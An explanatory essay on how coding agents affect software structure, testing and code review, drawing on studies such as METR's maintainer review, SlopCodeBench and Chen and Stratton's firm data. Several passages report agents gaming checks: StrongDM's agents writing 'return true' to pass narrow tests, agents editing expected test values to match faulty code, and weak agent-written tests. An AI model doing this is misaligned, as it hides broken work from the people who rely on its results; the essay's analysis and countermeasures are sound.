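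Suppose a shop stores its prices in cents, and thirty files each divide by 100 before charging a customer. The shop then starts selling in Japan, where the yen has no smaller unit. Someone has to change all thirty files, and if they miss one, a customer pays 50 yen for a 5,000-yen item. If a pricing module hides how the shop stores prices, only that module has to change.

Parnas expected modules to make programs quicker to develop, easier to change and easier to understand. In a summary of his paper, Chidera (2022) explains that development would be quicker because separate groups could work on separate modules and rarely need to talk. This mostly saves labour. Making programs easier to change, like avoiding duplication, reduces the number of edits needed and also prevents the harm caused by missing one.

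Code that is easier to understand can help agents as well as people. Nobody can keep thirty files in mind, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. At about ten tokens a line, a million lines of code come to ten million tokens, so a model with room for one million could see only a tenth of the program at a time.

### A million lines that nobody typed

In late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI started a new product in an empty repository, with the rule that no person would write any of its code. Lopopolo (2026) describes the project in *Harness engineering*. (A harness is everything around an agent that guides its work, such as tools, checks and documents.) Codex wrote the program, its tests, its documentation and the file of instructions for later Codex sessions. After five months, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged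 about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. By then the team had grown to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI and some outside testers used the product. The team estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on the repository rather than on Codex. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers worked out what it was missing and had it build that, instead of writing the code themselves or telling it to try harder. For example, they made it possible to start a separate copy of the product for every change, with its own logs and measurements. Codex could then click through the screens, reproduce a fault and confirm that its fix worked. It could also test whether it had met a requirement such as "start in under 800 milliseconds".

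### Rules that run as checks

The team divided each area of the product, such as its settings, into the same six layers, which run from data definitions to screens. Code may depend only on layers closer to the data definitions. Anything that every area needs, such as logins, has to come in through a single interface. In an online shop built this way, the code that saves an order could not rely on the code that draws the checkout page, so redesigning the page could not stop the shop from saving orders.

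Automated checks, all written by Codex, enforce these rules. Some are linters, which scan code for forbidden patterns, and others test the program's structure. The checks also cover the format of log entries, the naming of data types, file size and some reliability requirements. Codex must check the form of any data where it enters the program, but it may choose how.

Each error message includes instructions for the repair. In the shop, one might look like this:

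```
orders/storage.ts uses code from orders/checkout-page.ts
Storage code must not depend on screens.
Move the shared function to orders/types.ts and import it from there.
```

Like the compiler errors in Bun's port, these checks work even if everyone has forgotten the rule. In a long session, early instructions may drop out of the model's context, according to AI Engineer's *Harness Engineering*, a summary of a talk by Lopopolo. When an agent breaks a rule, the failed check puts that rule back in its context.

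Lopopolo says companies usually put off such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. A few people who talk every day can keep a program consistent without one. But seven engineers who each merge 3.5 pull requests a day add about 25 changes daily, and the agents that write them keep no memory between sessions, so the team had as much trouble keeping its code consistent as a much larger company would.

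The team was far more relaxed about style. Its code doesn't always look the way people would like, but Lopopolo accepts this as long as it is correct, maintainable, and understandable to later agents.

### A map in place of a manual

Programmers used to neglect documentation partly because they could ask a colleague instead. Agents can't do this, so when the engineers agreed on a design in a chat thread, Codex had no access to the decision until someone added it to the repository.

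The team first put all its guidance into one large file, which worked badly. The file took up context that Codex needed for the task and the code. It marked so many things as important that Codex couldn't pick out the ones that mattered. Its rules soon went out of date, and automated checks couldn't find the stale ones.

The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents. It points to a folder of separate documents:

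- design decisions, with a note of whether anyone has verified them
- descriptions of what the product should do
- a description of the database
- plans for complex work, with a log of progress and decisions
- known flaws that the team has not yet fixed
- a quality grade for each area and layer of the product

An agent can start from the short file and read only what its task requires. Automated checks look for broken links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly compares the documents with the program's real behaviour and proposes corrections. When engineers repeat a review comment, they can add it to the documents. If the problem continues, they turn the comment into an automated check.

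Agents have therefore removed most of the work of documenting code, but they have also made the documentation's accuracy more important. A longtime team member may notice that a page is wrong, but an agent has no memory of the project to check it against.

The team applied the same reasoning to libraries, preferring old, stable ones, which models tend to handle well because of their training. It also had Codex write a small function to limit how many tasks run at once, because that was easier than working around a library whose behaviour Codex couldn't inspect.

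### Fridays spent on cleaning

Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones. For a time the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, removing what they called "AI slop", and they could not keep up. They then wrote principles for agents to apply. For example, agents should use shared helper functions instead of writing new ones, which is the old rule against duplication, and they must not guess the structure of incoming data. Codex tasks now regularly search for violations, update the quality grades and open small refactoring pull requests. An engineer can review most of these pull requests in less than a minute.

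OpenAI's team refactors more than most teams did before code became cheap to generate, but it now leaves the work to coding agents. Lopopolo compares untidy code to a high-interest loan that is best repaid in small, steady amounts. This is almost the opposite of the claim that messy code is now like borrowing at zero interest.

### Looser rules for merging

The team loosened its rules for accepting changes. Few checks can block a pull request. Human review is optional, and agents do most of the reviewing. If a test fails only some of the time, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that agents produce far more than people can attend to, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this approach would be irresponsible for a team with low output.

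Easy corrections don't undo the harm a fault has already done, however, so the policy suits a test product used mainly by the company's own staff much better than it would suit a bank. Tests that fail occasionally deserve particular care, since some of these failures come from real faults that depend on timing. vinext had a fault of this kind, which mixed up sessions only when two requests overlapped.

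Lopopolo gives no figures for faults or outages, for the cost of the tokens, or for how often agents had to redo work. The team didn't build anything similar without the layers and checks, so nobody can tell which rules helped. OpenAI sells Codex, and an article about its success is good publicity. Lopopolo acknowledges that the team doesn't know whether the program's structure will hold together over several years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, welcomes the approach but argues that a harness can capture only part of what experienced developers know. It recommends using a harness to direct developers' attention to where they are most useful, rather than to replace them.

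### People who inherit code written with AI

Experiments can show more directly whether tidy code still matters. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues tested whether code written with AI is harder for other people to change. Nearly all of their 151 participants were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small recipe website, some with AI and some without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of those solutions at random and extended it without AI.

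The median time for the second task was 136 minutes for people who inherited code written with AI and 173 minutes for the rest. Individual times varied so much that inheriting such code could plausibly make people anywhere from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The two groups had similar test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) and similar code quality scores.

This result is reassuring only about large effects. The researchers had calculated that the second phase needed 128 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. It had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting one. Many participants took breaks and later estimated their working time from memory. The tools date from late 2024, before coding agents were common.

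The quality score, CodeHealth, runs from 1 to 10 and falls when code contains patterns that people find hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. It is an average, so it doesn't measure how much code there is to maintain. One participant's AI added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library, compared with a median of 123 for AI users. The resulting code had the second-highest score in the first phase.

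Each program also went through only two changes. The second task added a search by cost to the first task's search by time. Seven of the 40 people who inherited AI-assisted code introduced an overly complex condition, usually by adding cost to a long existing one, compared with one of the other 35. This hints at what more changes might do, since one long condition does little harm but a program that grows this way for years becomes hard to change.

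### Complexity in projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed whole projects for months. They matched 806 open-source projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They compared how much each group changed. If complexity had risen by 50% in the Cursor projects and by 10% in the others over the same months, only the difference would count as Cursor's effect. The comparison is fair if the two groups would have developed alike without Cursor, and they did follow similar paths before adoption.

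In the first month, projects with Cursor added nearly four times as many lines as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and stayed up. Code complexity rose by about 42%, although the paper's discussion gives 25%. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, which could easily be due to chance.

Most of the extra complexity came from the projects' growth. Complexity here is a total for the whole program, so larger programs usually have more. After adjusting for project size and pace of work, He et al. still found 9% more complexity in projects with Cursor, but no increase in warnings.

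He and colleagues also found that when a project became more complex, its developers added fewer lines the following month. They describe a cycle in which fast work makes the code messier, which slows later work. Their estimates suggest this explains only a small part of what happened, because complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel out the gain from Cursor. It seems more likely that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped, which wouldn't show up in a settings file. The data ends in August 2025, so it is better evidence about how people used early agents than about how agents affect code today.

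### Agents in tidy and untidy code

If agents now make most changes, it matters more whether *they* find tidy code easier. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, took 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests, half of them with a CodeHealth score of at least 9. They asked several models to tidy each program without changing what it did, and then ran its tests. This table shows how often the models broke a program:

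| Model or agent | Tidier programs | Untidier programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 19% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% |

All five of the smaller models in the study did clearly better with tidy code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, the difference could be due to chance, but the study tested them on only 1,000 programs and could have missed a small effect. Claude Code also made cautious changes, often only renaming variables and adjusting the layout, which made it easy to avoid breaking anything.

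Borg, Tornhill and colleagues conclude that code that suits people also suits AI, though their results suggest that the advantage shrinks as models improve. Some of them work for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth. The programs they tested were 60 to 120 lines long, short enough for a model to read all at once, so the study cannot show whether structure helps an agent find its way around a large program. Even Claude Code broke about one program in twenty when its only task was to refactor, so a team that refactors constantly needs good tests.

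### Programs that agents extend themselves

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents have to keep building on their own code. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add two more languages, then searches by the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. The agent starts each stage with its earlier code and the new requirements, but without its earlier conversation or the tests. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every function at the start will have to rewrite much of that code to support the other languages.

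The researchers measured how far complexity had collected in a few large functions. They counted the independent paths through each function, which is roughly the number of decisions it makes plus one, and combined this with its length:

weight = paths × √(lines of code)

"Erosion" is the share of a program's total weight in functions with more than ten paths. A function's weight is its number of paths times the square root of its line count. For example, two functions with 4 paths and 16 lines each weigh 4 × 4 = 16, and a third with 12 paths and 36 lines weighs 12 × 6 = 72. A program made up of these three functions has an erosion of 72 out of 104, or 69%. Splitting the large function into three simple ones would reduce erosion to zero.

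Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in 473 open-source projects written mainly by people. It increased during 77% of the agents' attempts. In one attempt by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, with a nearly identical block of code for each of seven options. The agents' programs also had more than twice the share of redundant or duplicated lines found in the open-source projects.

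No agent got through every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, with 29 of the 196 stages fully correct, including on the tests from earlier stages. When Orlanski and colleagues told agents to avoid clutter and needless complexity, three models wrote much tidier code but got no more stages right. One of them was GPT-5.5, whose erosion fell from 49% to 21% while its fully correct stages fell from 29 to 18. These instructions made the code cleaner from the start but generally didn't stop it from getting worse. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

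Other experiments give agents the same task in different code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of some functions from real projects and had an agent write replacements. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests, then gave the agent a further task, once in its own version and once in the original. Success rates were lower in the agent's version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task collection, with the largest drop from 45% to 32%. Standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain the difference. The best clues were small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors.

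*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* points to a similar cause. The study used 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. Agents made each later change once in the developers' code and once in code containing their own earlier changes. They succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often in their own code. In two-thirds of those cases, though, the agents' code was already failing tests for an earlier change, and the agents had never seen those tests. The disadvantage disappeared when their code passed all the earlier tests and the next task still needed doing.

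Both experiments suggest that slightly wrong code causes more problems for agents than ugly code does. In one sequence, an agent wrote code that split text into lines incorrectly, then reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed again. The same agent completed that task when working in the developers' version. Code that passes the tests can still contain such faults, which would explain why Patel and colleagues found a difference among versions that had all passed.

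### How much structure agents need

There is now decent evidence that making code readable for humans matters less than it did. Stronger models depend little on whether a short piece of code is tidy, and asking agents for cleaner code didn't help them extend it. Teams probably don't need to spend hours debating the ideal length of a function.

There is much less evidence about modules. The median project in the experiment with sequences of changes had 1,744 lines of Python, and the programs in *SlopCodeBench* went through at most eight stages. An agent can search a small program thoroughly before each edit. In a million-line program it has to leave some code unread, which is safer when module boundaries really hide design decisions. OpenAI's product is large enough to test this, but it has no comparison group.

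Even an agent with unlimited context would benefit from some boundaries, because they also limit what a mistake can affect. If only the pricing module can change a price, a fault in the checkout page cannot alter what customers owe. Enforcing such a rule used to require constant attention from senior engineers. An agent can now write the check in an afternoon and repair most of the violations, so small teams can enforce rules that only large companies used to.

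People still have to read some of the code when they review a risky change or when something breaks and the agent can't find the cause. Good names help both people and agents, since agents often find code by searching for words. A wrong name is worse than a vague one. If a function called `priceWithTax` returns the price without tax, a person or agent looking for the fault may read the name and never open the function.

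## What passing tests missed in agents' patches and rewrites

When agents extended their own code, some of it passed every test and still caused failures later. A test checks a program only on the inputs that its author chose. Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more, and an agent writes this:

```
function discount(total) {
  return total > 100 ? total * 0.10 : 0;
}
```

A store's code should take 10% off orders of $100 or more. One test checks that a $50 order gets no discount, and another checks that a $200 order gets $20 off. Both pass, but a customer who spends exactly $100 pays $10 too much because the code uses `>` (more than) instead of `>=` (at least). The tests prove only that the code is right for those two totals. Well-chosen totals make it likely that the code is right for others too, but a test can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to check for, such as a program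 that gives correct answers very slowly.

### Writing the test first

In test-first development, programmers write a failing test, then just enough code to make it pass. Nagappan and colleagues reported in 2008 that products from four test-first teams at Microsoft and IBM had 40% to 90% fewer faults per line before release than similar products at the same companies. Managers estimated that initial development took 15% to 35% longer. The teams weren't randomly chosen, and later experiments found much smaller benefits. In a 2016 replication, Fucci and colleagues saw no clear difference between writing tests before the code and writing them after. In a 2017 study of professionals, they concluded that working in small, steady steps mattered more than whether the tests came first.

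The extra time is a minor objection when an agent writes the tests, and running each new test before the fix to see it fail has become more useful. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which agents tried to make programs faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 brought the intended gain, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the new tests also passed on the old, slow code. Some of those tests may have been meant to check that the program's answers stayed the same, which is worth doing, but they couldn't show that it had become faster. A team can automatically run every new test on the old code and ask for an explanation if it passes.

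### Maintainers judge 296 patches

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from popular Python projects. An agent gets the old code and a description of the problem, and succeeds if its patch (its set of changes) passes tests taken from the project. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest whether they would accept such patches. They reviewed 296 patches, covering 95 problems. All the patches had passed the tests, except those in a small side check.

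The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions involve a good deal of personal judgement. METR allowed for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

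Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the agents' passing patches. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason:

- The patch didn't solve the problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It solved the problem but broke other code.
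- The code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the first two are faults that better tests could have caught, so the rejections don't show that half of the passing patches were broken. The mix of reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

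The agents had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments the way a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The tasks were also small, with the human patches changing about 17 lines on average.

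Tests can also reject good code. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. For example, a test might require the message "Discount applied: $20.00" and fail a correct program that displays "You saved $20.00".

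### Newer models, stricter grading

All five models METR tested are now old. The closest newer figures come from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build its benchmark, spending about 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark checks each patch against hidden tests and a list of the maintainers' requirements, including the project's conventions.

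On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. A patch scores zero if it breaks any requirement that would block a merge, and otherwise earns a weighted share of the remaining points, so the scores are not acceptance rates. Cognition also made the tasks larger and the standards higher than in version 1.1, where the same two models scored 54.6% and 53.3%. The scores therefore can't show whether the gap that METR found has narrowed, but they show that strong models from late 2026 still often missed things maintainers wanted.

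In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, Miguel de Icaza (2026), who maintains a library for terminal windows, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests he receives. He says AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year.

### A database that searched every row

SQLite is a small database built into most phones and web browsers. *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code*, published on the KatanaQuant blog in March 2026, tested an AI-written Rust version of about 576,000 lines. The rewrite compiled, passed its own tests and could read SQLite's files. But it took 1,815 milliseconds to look up 100 rows by their primary key, the number that identifies each row, which was about 20,000 times as long as the 0.09 milliseconds SQLite took.

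A shop might create a table of customers and look one up like this:

```
CREATE TABLE customers (id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY, name TEXT);
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE id = 731204;
```

SQLite stores a table's rows in order of a hidden row number. An `INTEGER PRIMARY KEY` column is another name for that number, so SQLite can use it to go almost straight to the right row. In the rewrite, the query planner, which decides how to find the data, recognised the row number under its three built-in names, such as `rowid`, but not under a name the user had chosen, such as `id`. Looking up a row by `id` therefore meant checking every row in the table.

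In an ordered list, each comparison rules out half of the remaining rows. A million rows shrink to 500,000, then 250,000, and after 20 comparisons only one is left. Without the ordering, the database has to check all million rows, even after it finds a match, because there could be others.

| Rows in the table | Comparisons in an ordered search | Rows read in a full scan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
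| 100 | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 10,000 | about 700 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

The benchmark's table had only 100 rows, so the missed shortcut accounts for a factor of about 14. Most of the slowdown must have come from other waste, such as copying data and repeatedly reloading the table definitions. With a million rows, though, the scan would be by far the biggest problem. Looking up 100 customers would mean reading 100 million rows instead of making 2,000 comparisons.

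A test that creates three customers and looks one up would pass either way, and millions of similar tests wouldn't help. VibeSQL, another database written entirely by agents, passes all of the roughly 5.9 million tests in SQLLogicTest, according to its developers. That suite checks whether answers are correct but doesn't measure speed, so a database with the same flaw could pass every test. SQLRite's developers regularly time their small Rust database against SQLite. SQLRite's *Benchmarks* reports that this exposed some operations millions of times slower than in SQLite, which the developers then added to their list of things to fix.

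### Speed lost between C and Rust

Smaller losses of speed can occur even when a translation is faithful. In *Where Does the Performance Go?*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied C2Rust, which translates C programs into Rust by fixed rules, without AI. They timed 19 operations, such as compressing a file, from eight projects. The Rust version was more than 3% slower in 12 of the operations and more than 25% slower in eight. The largest slowdown, 62%, was in one of the methods that the xxHash library uses to compute short fingerprints of data, while another of its methods ran as fast as before.

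One cause was a safety check that Rust adds. A C program can write past the end of a list, which can corrupt other data. Rust first checks that the position is in the list, and its compiler removes the check if it can prove that the position is always valid. In one decompression program, two counters that each stayed below 16 picked a position in a list of 256, so the position was always valid. But the translated code was so tangled that the compiler couldn't prove this and kept the check.

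Yuan and colleagues then built a tool that uses GPT-5.4 to speed up translated code, and tried it on 41 operations from 12 other projects. Some of these had slowed down far more. One part of a web library took almost four times as long in Rust as in C, and the tool cut that to 12% longer than C. The tool sped up 40 of the 41 operations without changing any results. They also tried Codex with the same model, giving it half an hour per project and instructions to preserve the program's behaviour. Codex sped up many of the operations but changed the output of four.

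### When the author of the code also writes the tests

If the agent that wrote the discount function had misread "$100 or more" as "more than $100", it would probably write a test that expects no discount on a $100 order. The test would pass. If someone later corrected the function, it would fail and make the correction look like a mistake. A second person might also misread the rule, but probably not in the same way.

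*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found 2,717 edits that the task hadn't required in 6,724 agent patches. It then simulated undoing any edit that could be removed with the agent's own tests still passing. Of the unneeded edits, 22.7% couldn't be removed this way because the tests checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for. The tests also still passed without some edits that the task did need, so after the removals about one patch in eight no longer worked by the study's own standard.

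Many agent-written tests check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) sorted 86,156 changes to test files by how strongly they checked a program's results, and found weak checks or none in 80.2% of them. This figure makes agents' tests look worse than they are, because a change to an existing test file may adjust only the setup, leaving its checks as they were. Among new test files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the agent.

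Agents can also change a test to suit the code. If a test expects a $20 discount and the program gives $10, an agent that has to make the tests pass can correct the program or change the 20 to 10. Teams can prevent this by keeping important tests where the agent can't edit them. Tests that someone else wrote for another purpose are better still, and Bun's port benefited from a large suite written before the Rust code.

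### Hidden scenarios at StrongDM

StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's systems. In July 2025, three of its engineers set up a team that would write no code by hand, and they later stopped reviewing code as well. McCarthy (2026), the company's technology chief, reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team soon found agents taking shortcuts to pass narrow tests, such as writing `return true`. In a function that decides whether someone may open a file, that line would pass any test with an authorised user but would also let in everyone else.

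In response, the team wrote scenarios, which describe a user's task from beginning to end, and kept many of them outside the repository, where the agents writing the code can't see them. A language model judges each run, and the team calculates what fraction of all runs would probably have satisfied the user. McCarthy prefers this to pass or fail because much of the team's software contains AI and doesn't behave the same way every time. But an average can hide a serious fault. If 970 of 1,000 runs are satisfactory, the score is 97%, even if the other 30 all let former employees log in.

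StrongDM's product works with other companies' services, and testing against the real ones is slow and sometimes risky, so the team had agents build working imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google products. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, explains that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. They also had to make the imitations work with popular libraries programmers use to connect to the real services. Those libraries are an independent check, though an imitation could still differ from the real service in behavior the libraries don't use. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be unsafe to cause in the real services.

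This is the clearest case of cheap code generation making a new kind of testing affordable. McCarthy says engineers had long wanted such imitations but didn't ask their managers for them because they knew the answer would be no.

There is much less evidence that the method produces safe software. Willison saw working demonstrations when he visited in October 2025, but the team was only three months old. McCarthy gives no figures for faults or security flaws, and no comparison with code that people had reviewed. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that when AI both writes the code and judges it, the two may have the same blind spots. Hiding the scenarios stops the agents from writing code to fit them, but it doesn't help if the judge misunderstands what a user needs. Scenarios also become less useful if the team keeps having the agents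 fix whatever failed, because the code will gradually come to fit the scenarios anyway.

McCarthy also suggests that each engineer should spend at least $1,000 a day on tokens. Willison works this out at $20,000 a month and says the approach interests him much less at that price. But a team can use hidden scenarios and still review code, and a few dozen scenarios for its most important rules would cost far less.

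### Random inputs, deliberate faults and speed limits

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. It can find crashes on its own, but to find wrong answers it needs a way to recognise them. If an old version of the program exists, its answers can serve as the reference, as they did in Ladybird's port. Before trying to speed up the translated program, Yuan and colleagues' tool ran it several times on each generated input, discarded inputs that gave inconsistent results and recorded the remaining results as the reference. It then rejected any rewrite that changed a recorded result. This check probably explains much of the tool's advantage over Codex, which had only been told to be careful.

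Purely random inputs can easily miss a fault like the one in the discount function. If a fuzzer picks totals at random between $0.01 and $1,000, one in 100,000 will be exactly $100, so 10,000 attempts have a 90% chance of missing it. Good fuzzers therefore also try values near the limits that appear in the code.

A team with no old version to compare against can ask agents to write the same function twice and run both on many inputs. If the outputs differ, at least one version is wrong. This used to double the cost of programming, and few teams outside fields such as aviation could justify it. The method can miss a mistake that both versions share. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, each written by a different person, and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Two versions from one model are likely to share even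 more mistakes.

Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool makes a small deliberate fault in the program and runs the test suite, which should fail. If someone had written the discount function correctly, with `>=`, the tool might change it to `>`. The tests for $50 and $200 would still pass, showing that nobody has tested an order of exactly $100. Programmers have known the technique since the 1970s but seldom used it, partly because it takes a lot of computing. With 2,000 deliberate faults and a three-minute test suite, one round takes 100 hours of machine time. Someone also had to read through the faults that the tests had missed and write new tests for them. Agents can now do that part. Foster and colleagues reported in 2025 that engineers at Meta accepted 73% of the tests that a language model had written to catch deliberate faults. But mutation testing can't correct a misunderstanding.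 If the agent wrote `>` by mistake and its test expects no discount at $100, the test will fail when the tool changes `>` to `>=`, and the tool will count the correct code as a fault that the test caught.

A performance test would have caught the scan in the SQLite rewrite. The test could look up a customer in a table of 1,000 rows, then in a table of a million, and fail if the second lookup takes more than five times as long. An ordered search needs about 10 comparisons in the first table and 20 in the second, while a full scan takes 1,000 times as long in the second table as in the first. Normal variation in the computer's speed won't hide such a large difference. Slowdowns of a few percent are much harder to measure. Yuan and colleagues reserved a processor core for each run and timed the C and Rust versions alternately, usually 30 times each.

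Agents can write tests like these in minutes, but they may choose unrealistic data. *Merged, Not Measured* found that about a third of the performance tests and benchmarks it examined used a toy workload. In a ten-row table, for example, a full scan reads ten rows and an ordered search makes four comparisons, a difference too small to notice.

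## Code review at 655 firms using coding agents

Code review can catch problems that nobody thought to test for, but agents write far more code than people did, and reviewers read no faster than before.

### What reviewers expected and what they found

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied what review achieved at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 employees, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. The programmers' most common main reason for reviewing code was finding defects, which 44% ranked first. But only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as a forgotten special case, and five comments were about security. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code made up 29%.

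Counting comments understates the value of review. One comment that stops a shop from charging customers twice is worth more than fifty about variable names. Some programmers also write more carefully because they know a colleague will read their code. Even so, Bacchelli and Bird warned teams not to rely on review to find subtle faults. Linters and agents can now handle most comments about tidiness, so people have little reason to spend time on them.

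Reviewers also learn the code. If Ana writes a shop's invoice feature and Ben reviews it, Ben can fix it while Ana is on holiday. One manager at Microsoft valued review for grooming "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. Review also spreads responsibility, because nobody can change how the program behaves without a colleague knowing, and programmers become less protective of code they think of as their own.

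This learning matters more when an agent writes the code. When Ana writes a feature and Ben reviews it, they both know it. If an agent writes it, Ben may be the only person who has read it, and if a second agent reviews it, nobody has.

Reviewers at Microsoft said that understanding the change was the hardest part of their work. In the survey, 91% of programmers said they needed longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, which was usually deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. So a team can't get more good reviews just by assigning more reviewers.

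### Comparing firms that adopted agents at different times

The best evidence on how agents have affected code review comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps managers track engineering work. Jellyfish combines each firm's code history with its task lists, calendars and records of AI use.

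Chen and Stratton compared each firm's change after adopting agents with the change at firms that hadn't yet adopted them, much as He and colleagues did with Cursor. Comparing each firm only with its own past would be misleading, because a growing firm writes more code every year anyway. Economists call this method "staggered" difference-in-differences when, as here, firms start at different times. Suppose Firm A adopts agents in March and Firm B in September. Until September, B's growth is an estimate of how much A would have grown without agents. After that, B is no longer a fair comparison for A, but a third firm that still hasn't adopted agents can be compared with both. The researchers combine many such comparisons into an average effect.

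The method assumes that early and late adopters would have followed similar trends without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that a firm's starting date depends a good deal on how long its security checks, legal approval and trials take, which has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. That is plausible, but the assumption would fail if many firms adopted agents just as they began a big new product, because their output would have risen anyway.

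The estimates are also averages across whole firms, so if only half of a firm's engineers use agents, the effect on those engineers is larger than the estimate.

### More pull requests and longer waits

The August version of the paper covered 718 firms up to March 2026. A November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August. The software developer Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its main results:

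| Measure | Change after a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from opening a pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

An issue is a task on a firm's to-do list, and it counts as resolved once the finished work is in use. Firms could have started putting more work into each issue, which would hide some of the gain. Chen and Stratton checked for this in August by predicting how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign of it.

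The estimate for finished work may well change again. In August, lines of code were up 30% and pull requests 23%, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues, but the November estimate is above that limit. The newer data covers five more months and a different set of firms, so the change may come from better agents or from the sample.

Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 43.4% more labour into review and 22.7% less into coding. If these percentages can be combined, review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%, and review labour per line of code hardly changed. Most of the extra delay was therefore probably waiting, including waits between rounds of comments. In the August version of the paper, a larger share of changes also needed revision, which sends them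 back to the reviewer.

Queues can lengthen much faster than the work arriving in them. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten pull requests a day and they arrive at random times. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time to get through, in days, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

A pull request takes a quarter of a day on average when six arrive each day, and half a day when eight arrive. A third more work doubles the delay, even though the reviewer reads each change as quickly as before.

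Firms can't easily solve this by hiring, because a new engineer needs time to learn a system before reviewing it well. In the November data, people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, which fits what programmers told Bacchelli and Bird about unfamiliar files.

### Whether review is still catching faults

The day before reading the update, Woodruff had published an essay saying that most teams respond to the extra code by approving changes without really reading them. He withdrew the claim because reviews are slower and have more comments, which suggests that reviewers are reading the changes. He now thinks that review still works as a safeguard, even under heavy load. Firms submit many more pull requests, but finished work rises much less and bug reports don't rise at all, so he concludes that reviewers are catching the bad changes and sending them back.

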